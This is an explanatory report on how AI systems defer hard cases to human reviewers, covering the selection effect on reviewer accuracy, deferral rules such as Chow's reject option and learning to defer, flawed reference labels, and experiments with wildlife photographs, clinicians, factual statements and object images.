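# How well human reviewers judge the hard cases that AI systems defer

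## How AI systems pass cases to people

Many organisations use AI systems that decide some cases and hand the others to people. A hospital might let software clear the X-rays that look normal and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. A social media platform might have software remove obvious spam and leave borderline posts to its moderators. This report uses "deferral" to mean handing a case to a person. Researchers have studied deferral for decades. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, cites work from 1970. Deferral appeals to organisations because the machine handles the routine work and people spend their time on the cases that need judgement.

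An AI system defers cases to a person when its confidence in them is low, so the deferred cases are not a random sample of the work. If people also find these cases difficult, a reviewer who is right nine times out of ten on ordinary cases will be right less often on the deferred ones, and an organisation that relies on the reviewer's usual accuracy will overestimate how much review protects it.

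### One case from start to finish

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how AI systems pass cases to people in hospital audits. They gave sixteen AI agents (language models with tools for searching records and doing calculations) 750 questions about patients' records. One type of question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to compare the patient's levels of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, from before and after the scan, apply the clinical criteria, and give a verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

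If the agent answers "yes" with 70% confidence and the hospital has set the threshold at 80%, the system defers the case to a clinician, who decides it. At 85% confidence, the agent's answer would have stood without human review. Many simpler models return only a score between 0 and 1. For these, *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes using two thresholds. A score below the lower one counts as "no", a score above the upper one counts as "yes", and the system defers everything in between.

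Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain from a prediction. The case may be ambiguous, because the available information does not settle the answer or the model is too simple to capture the pattern. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. A clinician may recognize a condition that is new to the model, but a blurred scan is hard for her to read too.

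An agent's confidence is a rough guide to whether its answer is right. In the hospital audit, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same agent about 56% of the time for the worst agent and 71% for the best, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers therefore receive many cases that the model had right. One agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave only five different levels of confidence, and the only threshold that met the researchers' target sent every case to review.

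Deferral also differs from a model answering "I don't know". *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, explains that a model learns to give that answer in training, whereas the organisation running the model adds deferral afterwards and can choose any threshold.

The hospital example uses confidence-based deferral, in which the system passes a person the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed, trains the deferral rule on estimates of both the model's errors and the person's. If a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment and the doctor is even worse, confidence-based deferral sends those cases to the doctor, while learning to defer can keep them with the model.

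Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, points out that learning to defer needs a prediction from every reviewer on every training case, which ordinary operations rarely produce. It also doesn't always work better than deferring based on the model's uncertainty alone. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that, in tests on glaucoma images, two learned rules began well but deteriorated at around 15% and 40% deferral, while three of four rules using only the model's uncertainty kept improving.

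### The basic measures

Coverage is the share of all cases the AI system decides by itself. The deferred cases form the review queue, so at 90% coverage, one case in ten goes to the queue. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system keeps. Queue accuracy is the share of deferred cases that reviewers decide correctly.

Researchers measure reviewers' accuracy against a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. Medical writers used to call this a "gold standard", but Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that many now prefer "reference standard" because the standard itself has flaws. Some reference labels are much more reliable than others. For a Danish breast screening programme, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, took theirs from the national pathology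 register and followed women for up to 24 months. For the galaxy photographs in an experiment by Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, the reference label is a majority vote among 30 people. A reviewer who disagrees with the majority then counts as wrong by definition, which is a problem on hard cases because those are the ones on which votes split.

Prevalence is the share of cases in a set that belong to the class people are looking for. In the Danish records, 578 of 54,808 women had breast cancer, a prevalence of about 1%. When the class is this rare, a single accuracy figure leaves out most of what a hospital wants to know, so medicine also uses separate measures for the sick and the healthy. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the first reader's results were as follows.

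| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's verdict positive | 379 | 1,560 |
| Reader's verdict negative | 199 | 52,670 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader found, here 379 of 578, or 65.6%. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader cleared, here 97.1%. The positive predictive value is the share of women with a positive verdict who had cancer, here 379 of 1,939, or about 20%. The negative predictive value is the share of women with a negative verdict who were healthy, here 99.6%. Trevethan warns that people often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value.

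Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to gathering evidence on diagnostic tests, gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. When half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when one in twenty has it, only 19% are. According to the guide, sensitivity and specificity stay the same as long as the settings and populations are similar. A review queue is a different population, because the system fills it with cases that were hard for the model. Nobody can assume that a reviewer's usual sensitivity applies to the queue without checking it there.

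### Two meanings of "worse than the base rate"

People sometimes say that reviewers do worse than the base rate on deferred cases, and the phrase covers two quite different claims.

The selection effect can make reviewers do worse on deferred cases than on all cases combined. Suppose a moderator is right on 90% of all posts but on only 70% of the deferred ones. If the 20-point gap is due to how the system chose which posts to defer, that gap is the selection effect. The Danish records show a similar drop, although no AI system chose the cases. After the two radiologists had settled their disagreements, the programme found 72.0% of all cancers but only 47.2% of those in women with the densest breast tissue, where tumours are harder to see. The second figure is imprecise because that group had just 36 cancers (the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 65%). Accuracy hardly reflects the drop.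 It was 97.4% over all women and 96.9% in the densest group, because nearly everyone in both was healthy.

The phrase can also mean that reviewers fall below the majority-class baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common answer. The first Danish reader judged 96.8% of the women correctly, whereas calling every mammogram clear would have been correct for 98.9%. But the radiologist found 379 of the 578 cancers, and calling every mammogram clear would have found none. Similarly, where few posts break the rules, a moderator who marks every post "harmless" scores very well but never finds a harmful one.

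Compared with always answering "no cancer", a reader gains one correct answer for each cancer found and loses one for each false alarm. A reader therefore beats this baseline only if more than half of their positive verdicts are right. The first Danish reader found 379 cancers and raised 1,560 false alarms, and so gave 1,181 fewer correct answers than the baseline. This comparison treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up examination as equally bad, but screening programmes do not. Whether the review is worth having depends on how much weight each kind of error is given.

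When the classes are closer to balanced, the baseline is a more meaningful test. In the hospital audit, the most common verdict, "yes", was correct in 46.9% of cases, so a clinician who scored below that would do worse than someone who always answered "yes". A clinician could easily score well below her own average on the deferred cases and still be well above this baseline. The baseline must be calculated from the deferred cases, since their mix of classes may differ from the mix in all cases.

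### What review adds

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases with a coverage of 80%. The table shows how many answers would be correct if the model decided every case, and how many if reviewers did.

| | Cases | Model right | Reviewers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the system keeps | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Cases the system defers | 200 | 120 | 140 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 880 | 900 |

Queue accuracy is 70%, which looks poor next to the reviewers' average of 90%. But the model would have been right on only 60% of the same cases. The gain from review is the reviewer's chance of being right on a case minus the model's chance, and here it averages 10 points over the queue. Team accuracy is the share of all cases that the system and the reviewers together get right. Chatrath and colleagues give the general form:

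team accuracy = coverage × model's accuracy on the cases it keeps + (1 − coverage) × queue accuracy

In the example, the team's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, against 88% for the model alone. Reviewers working without the model would also have reached 90%, but they would have had to read five times as many cases. Review therefore helps here despite a large selection effect. It can also do harm when queue accuracy is higher than in the example. If reviewers are right on 85% of a queue on which the model would have scored 88%, review makes the team slightly less accurate than the model alone.

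A model accuracy of 60% on deferred cases is realistic. The researchers used half of the hospital cases to choose thresholds. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, was right on 72.5% of those cases. Its accuracy was 83.7% on the half of them in which it was most confident, and so about 61% on the half in which it was less confident.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would judge 90% of the deferred cases correctly, but they did not have anyone review those cases. On that assumption, Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were almost tied in accuracy, needed review of 29.6% and 39.2% of cases respectively to qualify at a target of 76% team accuracy. The researchers calculated that, to qualify, the GPT-5.4 arrangement requires reviewers to get at least 80.5% of the deferred cases right, and the Sonnet 5 arrangement requires at least 67.7%. If clinicians managed 75%, only the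 Sonnet 5 arrangement would qualify. The researchers note that deferred cases may be harder than others and that reviewers' accuracy on them may change with the deferral threshold.

### Kinds of evidence

Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older method of penalizing the model by a fixed amount for each case it passes on. The proof leaves open whether any real reviewer's expected loss is that uniform.

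In the same paper, Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers, some of which they made inconsistent by adding noise to their answers on certain groups. Such simulations can show how large an effect would be if real reviewers behaved like the simulated ones. The 90% used in the hospital audit is also an assumption rather than a measurement.

In a controlled experiment, Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each sort 150 deferred galaxy images into two classes, and varied the mix of classes between groups. Because they controlled this, they can attribute a difference in accuracy between groups to the mix. But the task needed no expertise, and the researchers had removed low-quality and unusual images beforehand, so the size of any effect may not carry over to a hospital.

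In a reader study, many professionals judge the same set of cases, so differences between their results can't come from some of them having easier cases. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, and their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97%. But the set was artificial. About 15% of the readings were of women with cancer, compared with 1% of women in the Danish programme. Average specificity was 64%, compared with 97% in the Danish programme. That gap may be partly due to differences between the radiologists, but it is a good reason to use reader studies to compare readers or methods and to be wary of using them to predict performance at work.

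Operating records show what reviewers do with real caseloads and real consequences. Errors appear in them only if someone follows the cases up, as in the Danish registers; a harmful post that both the system and the moderator passed may leave no trace. Deferral creates a second gap, because the log holds no human answer for the cases that the system decides by itself. Without those answers, nobody can calculate the reviewers' average over all cases or the selection effect. An organisation can fill that gap by also sending its reviewers a random sample of the cases that the system would have kept.

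## Why theory predicts lower accuracy on deferred cases

A short formula gives the size of the selection effect. Let h be the chance that a reviewer would judge a given case correctly. It might be 0.99 for a sharp photograph and 0.6 for a blurred one. Let D equal 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The reviewers' average accuracy over all cases is E[h], where E stands for an average, and P(D) is the share of cases the system defers.

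Queue accuracy is the average of h over the deferred cases alone. To find it, multiply h by D for every case, which turns the kept cases into zeros, take the average, and divide by the share of deferred cases. The result is E[hD] / P(D). The covariance of h and D, written Cov(h, D), is by definition E[hD] minus E[h] × P(D). Substituting gives

queue accuracy = E[h] + Cov(h, D) / P(D)

Queue accuracy falls below the reviewers' average exactly when the covariance is negative, meaning that the system tends to defer cases on which reviewers are less accurate (low h). If the system deferred cases at random, the covariance would be zero apart from chance, and reviewers would be as accurate on the queue as on other cases.

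Survey statisticians use the same identity. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, applied it to the gap between the people who answer a survey and the whole population. It is exact and needs no assumptions about probability, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Meng also splits the gap into three factors, which for a review queue are

selection effect = correlation of h and D × √((1 − P(D)) / P(D)) × standard deviation of h

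The standard deviation measures how much h varies from case to case. If all cases are equally hard for people, it is zero, and no choice of queue can produce a selection effect. The square root depends only on the share of cases the system defers. It is 1 when the system defers half of all cases, 3 when it defers one in ten, and about 10 when it defers one in a hundred, so even a weak correlation can matter when that share is small. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in a survey before the 2016 US election. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

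### A worked example

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 cases, and the same 1,000 are hard for the model and for people.

| | Cases | Reviewers right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 98% | 99% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 70% | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 95.2% | 95.1% |

The system defers the hard cases, which make up 10% of the total. Reviewers are correct on 70% of these and on 95.2% of all cases. The covariance between reviewer correctness (h) and deferral (D) is E[hD] − E[h] × P(D) = (0.1 × 0.70) − (0.952 × 0.1) = −0.0252. Dividing by P(D), which is 0.1, gives a selection effect of −25.2 percentage points, the difference between reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases and their accuracy overall.

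The reviewers make 300 errors in the queue, but a planner who knows only their average would expect 48. Adding the model's 90 errors on the easy cases gives a total of 390, nearly three times the 138 the planner would expect. Deferral is still worthwhile, because the model alone would make 490 errors. But if the reviewers were right on only 55% of the hard cases, they would make 450 errors and the total would be 540, so deferral would do harm. Their average over all cases would still be 93.7%, so a planner who saw only that figure would not suspect a problem.

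The gap between the model's two accuracies resembles one in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, a 2021 study of wildlife photographs. That study's model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

The next table keeps the original accuracies (70% for people on hard cases) and changes only which cases the system defers.

| Deferred cases | Queue accuracy | Total errors |
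|---|---|---|
| None | – | 490 |
| 1,000 at random | 95.2% | 489 |
| 500 hard, 500 easy | 84% | 445 |
| 1,000 hard | 70% | 390 |
| 1,000 hard, 1,000 easy | 84% | 400 |

Reviewers given a random queue look very accurate but prevent only about one error. They are least accurate on the queue where they prevent the most errors, so a manager who compared these arrangements by queue accuracy would choose the least useful one. Adding 1,000 easy cases to the 1,000 hard ones also raises queue accuracy, but it doubles the work and adds ten errors, because people are slightly less reliable than the model on easy cases.

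### Chow's reject option

The idea of withholding a machine's least certain answers goes back to C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. The rule uses a penalty for each kind of wrong answer and one fixed penalty for rejecting. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a modern statement of the rule, in which the system rejects a case if the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for rejecting, and otherwise answers.

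When the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected penalty for answering is the model's chance of being wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is to defer when the probability of "yes" falls between two thresholds. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a penalty of 0.2 for deferring puts the thresholds at 20% and 80%. The decision is the same whether the probability of "yes" is 88% or 96%. The system therefore only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

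Weighing a rejection against an error can be difficult, for instance when errors harm patients and reviews take up staff time. An organisation could instead set the highest error rate it will accept on the kept cases and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities are known, both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which rejects the cases with the highest expected loss. The three approaches differ only in where they put the threshold and how they treat cases exactly on it. In all three, the queue therefore consists of the cases on which the model is most likely to be wrong.

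Rejecting more cases brings diminishing returns. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), Chow's analysis implies that errors fall with each further rejection at a rate equal to the threshold. In the worked example, rejecting a hard case removes 0.4 expected errors from the model's total, and rejecting an easy one removes 0.01.

That total leaves out the errors of whoever receives the rejected cases. Chow's rule accounts for those errors only through the fixed cost of a rejection. If reviewers' time were free, the natural cost would be their chance of being wrong, and a planner who used their average error rate would set it at 0.048. The model's chance of being wrong on a hard case is 0.40, so the system would defer all the hard cases. If reviewers were right on only 55% of the hard cases, the planner's figure would rise to 0.063, but the system would still defer them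 all and make 50 more errors than the model would have made alone.

### Madras and colleagues' objection

Madras and colleagues object that a fixed cost ignores the strengths and weaknesses of the person who takes over. On some cases that person may be even less reliable than the model, like the doctor in the melanoma example. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with the person's own loss on each case:

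total loss = model's loss on the cases it keeps + person's loss on the cases it defers

The training loss can also include a penalty for each deferral. Minimizing this loss makes the system compare the classifier with the person case by case. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) describes a simpler way to make the comparison. A developer trains a classifier, then trains a second model to predict where the person will err. The system defers a case when the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the person. In the worked example, this rule would defer the hard cases if people were right on 70% of them and keep them if people were right on 55%.

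A drawback of the simpler method is that the classifier cannot adapt to the reviewer. Joint training lets the classifier concentrate on the cases it will keep, but Leitão points out that the classifier is then of little use on the cases it usually defers. It cannot give reviewers sound advice on those cases or take over if the reviewers are unavailable.

To test their objection, Madras and colleagues used records of US defendants to predict who would reoffend. They simulated a decision-maker with information the model lacked, then made it less accurate overall than the model by randomly reversing about 30% of its answers for younger defendants. Learning to defer was more accurate than the fixed-cost method at every deferral rate because it sent the decision-maker more cases involving older defendants, for whom its answers were reliable. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were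 more accurate than either alone. The system could find the decision-maker's weakness fairly easily because the researchers had confined it to one clearly defined group, and real reviewers' weaknesses may be harder to learn.

Learning to defer does not necessarily remove the selection effect either. In the original worked example, a perfect rule would defer exactly the 1,000 hard cases, because people are more accurate than the model on those and less accurate on the easy ones. Reviewers' accuracy on the queue would still be 70%.

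### When the effect shrinks or reverses

Confidence-based deferral lowers reviewers' accuracy on the deferred cases if the model's low confidence signals that it is likely to get those cases wrong and people also find them hard, but either condition can fail.

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) studied whether models make more errors when their confidence is low. When a model sorted 10,000 hospital stays into care pathways, its accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest. The relationship was less consistent for film ratings. Doku trained a model on earlier ratings, tested it on later ones, and measured confidence by how many ratings the user and the film already had. Leaving out the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but leaving out 25% increased it to 1.035.

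Doku's explanation is that a count of past ratings can reveal missing data, such as a new user with no history, but not missing context, such as a change in someone's taste. Measuring confidence by how much five versions of the model disagreed worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 when the system left out 25% of cases. If a confidence measure fails as the rating count does, the queue contains many ordinary cases, and reviewers may be nearly as accurate on it as they are on average. But the model's errors then stay among the cases it keeps, as they do with the random queue in the table.

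Having more information may also help people do well on cases that are hard for the model. In Madras and colleagues' melanoma example, the doctor can order further tests. Suppose extra information let reviewers judge 99% of the model's hard cases correctly. Their average over all 10,000 cases would be 98.1%, so their accuracy on the queue would be slightly above average instead of below it, and total errors would fall to 100.

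Even with the same information, people and models may find different cases hard. People can often recognise a case that is merely new to the model, but ambiguous cases tend to be hard for both. The selection effect should therefore be smaller when most deferred cases are novel than when most are ambiguous. It is zero if the cases that are hard for the model are no harder than average for people. Experiments are needed to measure how much human and model errors overlap.

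Extra information does not guarantee a good decision, though. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the machine has one piece of information about a case and the expert has another. Either of them alone is right half the time, so accuracy stays at one half however the system divides the cases between them. A predictor that combines the two pieces does better. Suppose, for instance, that two people each toss a coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Someone who sees only one coin has to guess, while someone who sees both always knows the answer. Deferral fails in the paper's example because the expert receives the case without the machine's information.

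The formula is limited because it treats h as a fixed property of each case. Pesenti and colleagues challenge the assumption that the deferral policy doesn't affect people's accuracy, because the mix of cases in a queue may change how people judge them. If it does, h for a deferred case differs from what it would have been in ordinary work, and the covariance accounts for only part of the gap between queue accuracy and the usual average.

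### Unreliable reference labels

Meng's identity gives the true gap only if the recorded values are accurate. Here, each recorded value is whether a reviewer's answer matched the reference label, and reference labels tend to be least reliable on hard cases.

Let r be the chance that the reference label is right. With two possible answers, a reviewer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

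measured accuracy = hr + (1 − h)(1 − r)

For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time and a label that is right 90% of the time, this gives a measured accuracy of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, six points below the reviewer's true accuracy. A perfect reviewer would score 90%, and someone who guessed would still score 50%.

Bad labels can even make a selection effect appear where there is none. Suppose reviewers are right on 90% of all cases, easy or hard, while the labels are perfect on easy cases and 80% right on hard ones. Measured accuracy would be 90% on the easy cases and 74% on the hard ones, and the whole 16-point drop would come from the labels.

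Comparisons between people and the model are more reliable, as long as both make errors independently of the errors in the labels. The measured gain from review is then the true gain multiplied by 2r − 1. In the worked example, with labels that are 90% right on hard cases, people would score 66% and the model 58%, so the true gain of 10 points would be measured as 8. Reviewers would still score higher, and anyone who knew r could calculate the true figures, but r is often unknown for hard cases.

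Errors are often correlated, however. If the reviewer and the people who made the label misread a scan in the same way, their shared mistake counts as a correct answer. Writing q for the chance that both are wrong, the general formula is

measured accuracy = h + r − 1 + 2q

With h = 0.8 and r = 0.9, independent errors give q = 0.02 and the same measured accuracy as before, 74%. If the reviewer is wrong every time the label is wrong, q is 0.1 and measured accuracy is 90%, ten points above the true 80%. Measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy whenever the reviewer is also wrong in more than half of the cases where the label is wrong. A reviewer trained by the people who wrote the labels could plausibly share that many of their mistakes.

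A model trained on labels from the same source can benefit in the same way, which may reverse its comparison with reviewers. Take the hard cases again, with reviewers right on 70%, the model on 60% and the labels on 90%. If the reviewers' errors are independent of the labels' errors, the reviewers score 66% against the labels. If the model reproduces every mistake in the labels, it scores 70% and looks more accurate than the reviewers, although it is ten points less accurate.

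Learning to defer requires reference labels that are independent of the reviewers, which Leitão lists as one of its often unfeasible requirements. In some work, the reviewer's decision determines whether a label exists at all. An online shop can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase go through. When an analyst declines an honest customer by mistake, nobody learns of the error, so the shop can find only wrongly approved purchases in its records.

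### What theory cannot settle

The formula gives the direction of the selection effect once the sign of the covariance is known, but it does not give the size of the covariance in any real task. The reviewers' average accuracy limits that size only loosely. In the worked example, reviewers with an average accuracy of 95.2% would make 480 errors if they judged all 10,000 cases. Anywhere from all to none of those errors could fall among the 1,000 deferred cases, so their accuracy on those cases could be anywhere from 52% to 100%.

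Including the model's 90 errors on the kept cases, the total could be anywhere from 90 to 570, compared with 490 for the model alone. The reviewers' average and the coverage therefore don't determine whether deferral helps. The limits are tighter for a larger queue. If the system deferred half of all cases, the same average would guarantee a queue accuracy of at least 90.4%. Organisations that send only a small share of cases to people therefore learn the least about queue accuracy from the reviewers' average.

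## Experiments in which people judge deferred cases

To find out how much human and model errors overlap, researchers have to give people the cases that were hard for a model and check their answers. Four experiments have done this, using wildlife photographs, hospital patients, factual statements and pictures of everyday objects. In the first three, people were less accurate where the model was weak. In the fourth, they were much more accurate on the deferred cases than on others, because the researchers had trained the deferral rule to pick cases that people were likely to get right.

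### Deferred wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* comes closest to testing an ordinary review queue. It used photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label pictures from motion-triggered cameras. About seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal, because something like wind or heat set off the camera. The researchers built a system to remove these. A model scored each picture's chance of containing an animal, and the system deferred pictures with scores in a middle range. It deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 pictures, a little under 1%. The researchers estimated that people would then have to check about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000, taking at most three hours instead of 302.

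The researchers recruited 198 people online, trained them briefly and asked each one whether there was an animal in each of 80 deferred pictures. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message about the model, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. The researchers randomly matched messages to pictures in four different ways, so that differences in accuracy would come from the messages rather than the pictures.

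| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Message that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The paper gives the two figures on the left, and the two on the right follow from its averages. Guessing would have scored 50%.

In the project's historical labels, an individual volunteer was right about 96% of the time. That figure and the 58.4% are not cleanly comparable, so the gap of nearly 38 points between them is not a reliable measure of the selection effect.

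One reason is that the researchers balanced the 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of them, whereas it was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. When participants could not see the prediction, they scored 66.3% on pictures the model got right and 50.5% on those it got wrong, so the balanced sample was harder for them than the full set of deferred pictures would have been. But weighting the two scores by the model's accuracy on all deferred pictures raises the participants' overall score only slightly, from 58.4% to 59.6%.

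The participants were also different people from the volunteers. They had little practice and received a flat fee, however well they did. They never judged ordinary pictures, so their accuracy on those is unknown.

The reference labels may also account for some of the gap. They came from a consensus of the volunteers, so each volunteer's vote helped decide what counted as right. Volunteers also labelled some pictures in groups of three and gave all three the same label, even if the animal had left by the last one. The researchers found only three such mistakes in a random sample of 400 pictures. But if an empty picture was labelled "animal", the model and the participants would both be marked wrong for calling it empty, so these mistakes could be more common among the pictures that seemed hard for both.

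Balancing the sample matters more for judging whether review was worthwhile. The paper compares the participants' best score, 61.9%, with the model's 50%, but the model would have scored 57.7% on the whole queue. If people shown no message would have scored 59.6% on that queue, review would have added only about two points, although the message about deferral might have added a few more.

### Where people and models make the same mistakes

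People did no better than guessing on the wildlife pictures that the model got wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, found a similar overlap between the errors of professionals and those of a model. They recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. About three-quarters were doctors, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause separately or together. For each patient, the clinicians read the history, test results and chest X-ray, estimated how likely each of the three causes was, and chose treatments. At least four physicians independently reviewed each patient's full record to provide the reference labels.

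Each clinician judged nine of 45 cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model gave a score for each of the three causes. The researchers assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Withholding some predictions in this way is called selective prediction. Unlike in ordinary deferral, the clinician decides every case and still sees the model's other predictions for the same patient.

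The model made 135 predictions for 45 patients, and 75% were right. The researchers used an idealised selection: knowing the right answers, they hand-picked 28 predictions to withhold. Only about 10% of the withheld predictions were right, compared with 91% of the other 107. Working without AI, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time for conditions whose predictions were withheld and 76% of the time for the rest.

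A real system cannot identify exactly which of its predictions are wrong, so it would also defer many that are right. If 60% of the deferred predictions were right, mixing the two groups in that proportion would put the clinicians' accuracy at about 71%, only two or three points below their average of about 73%. The drop could be larger in practice, because the cases in which a model has low confidence may also be hard for people, even when the model gets them right.

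Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how well people did when the model was uncertain, whether or not it was right. Participants recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% were true. Unlike the wildlife participants, these participants earned a bonus for each right answer.

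Without seeing the model's estimates, participants were right on 68.9% of all statements and on 64% of the uncertain ones, which the model gave a 40% to 68% chance of being true. This drop of about five points is much smaller than the gaps in the other two experiments. Participants did worse on statements that the model rated likely to be false (61%) and better on those it rated likely to be true (74%).

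The researchers conclude that people found statements the model was confident about only slightly easier to judge than those it was unsure about. One likely reason is that participants could search the web and the model could not. The model might be unsure about a statement on an obscure football club that a person could check in less than a minute. In the wildlife experiment, by contrast, participants had only the same picture as the model.

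### A rule that picks cases people find easy

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) found the opposite of the usual selection effect. They applied learning to defer to a task in which a person or model sorted distorted photographs of objects, such as bears, boats and aeroplanes, into 16 classes. Their system used the simpler version of that method, with a separate model to predict people's errors.

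The experiment had 196 participants in three groups, and each person classified 20 images. Two groups received images that the system had delegated, but the researchers told only one of these groups about the delegation. The third group received images at random.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, delegated images, told of the delegation | 84.5% |
| People, delegated images, not told | 83.7% |
| People, random images | 67.1% |
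| Model, delegated images | 60% |
| Model, all test images | 75.8% |

The people who didn't know about the delegation had the same instructions as those given random images but did almost 17 points better, so the difference must come from the images. The rule had chosen images that were hard for the model and easy for people.

Participants with delegated images also reported more confidence in their own ability, and Hemmer and colleagues used a statistical analysis to attribute part of the improvement to this confidence. But the researchers asked about it only after participants had classified their images. People with easier images probably noticed that the task was going well, so their confidence may be a result of the higher accuracy rather than a cause.

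The system and the people together were right on 80.0% of the images, about four points more than the model alone. These figures imply that the system delegated around 17% of the images, and that people would have been right on only about 64% of the images it kept. Images that were hard for both people and the model stayed with the model. A confidence-based rule would have sent many of those images to people, who would probably have been less accurate on the images they received. No group in the experiment judged images chosen by such a rule, so the results cannot show how much of the benefit came from predicting human errors.

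The high accuracy also depended on a dataset that already held several people's answers to every image, which Leitão notes is rare in ordinary work. The rule learned from a general pool of online workers, so it might do less well with a reviewer whose strengths are unusual.

Asking people to choose their own cases does not seem to be a good substitute. In an earlier classification experiment, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) found that people and an AI system together could outperform the system alone only when the system decided which cases to pass to people. When people decided which cases to pass to the system, they chose badly. They tried to follow the strategy the researchers gave them but lacked an accurate sense of what they knew.

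### Telling reviewers that the model has deferred

In the wildlife experiment, telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9% when they couldn't see its prediction. The researchers suggest that people took the message as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they couldn't check this because they didn't record how long people spent on each picture. The model had deferred on all 80 pictures, but participants didn't know that, and the message may have worked because it seemed to single out certain pictures. It might lose its effect in a real queue, where every case carries it.

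Hemmer and colleagues' two delegation groups differed by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. But with about 65 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit as large as the 3.5 points in the wildlife experiment. The images were also easier, which left less room for extra concentration to help.

The message may have made the clinicians' decisions somewhat worse. The next table covers the 28 predictions the idealised rule picked out. A false positive here is a treatment the patient didn't need, and a false negative is a needed treatment the clinician left out.

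| | Right decisions | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| With the predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| With the predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still left out more of the treatments that patients needed. These false negatives rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55% and missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but neither change was statistically significant.

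Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for pneumonia, for example, as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They had to answer a question on this point correctly before they could continue, but may have slipped back into the assumption later. Or the predictions still visible may have drawn their attention. If the screen showed a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure would come to mind more easily.

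The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and 2 points among those who had, which fits the idea that people misread the message until they get used to it. However, the study was too small to compare these groups reliably, and those who had used one were also older and more likely to be doctors.

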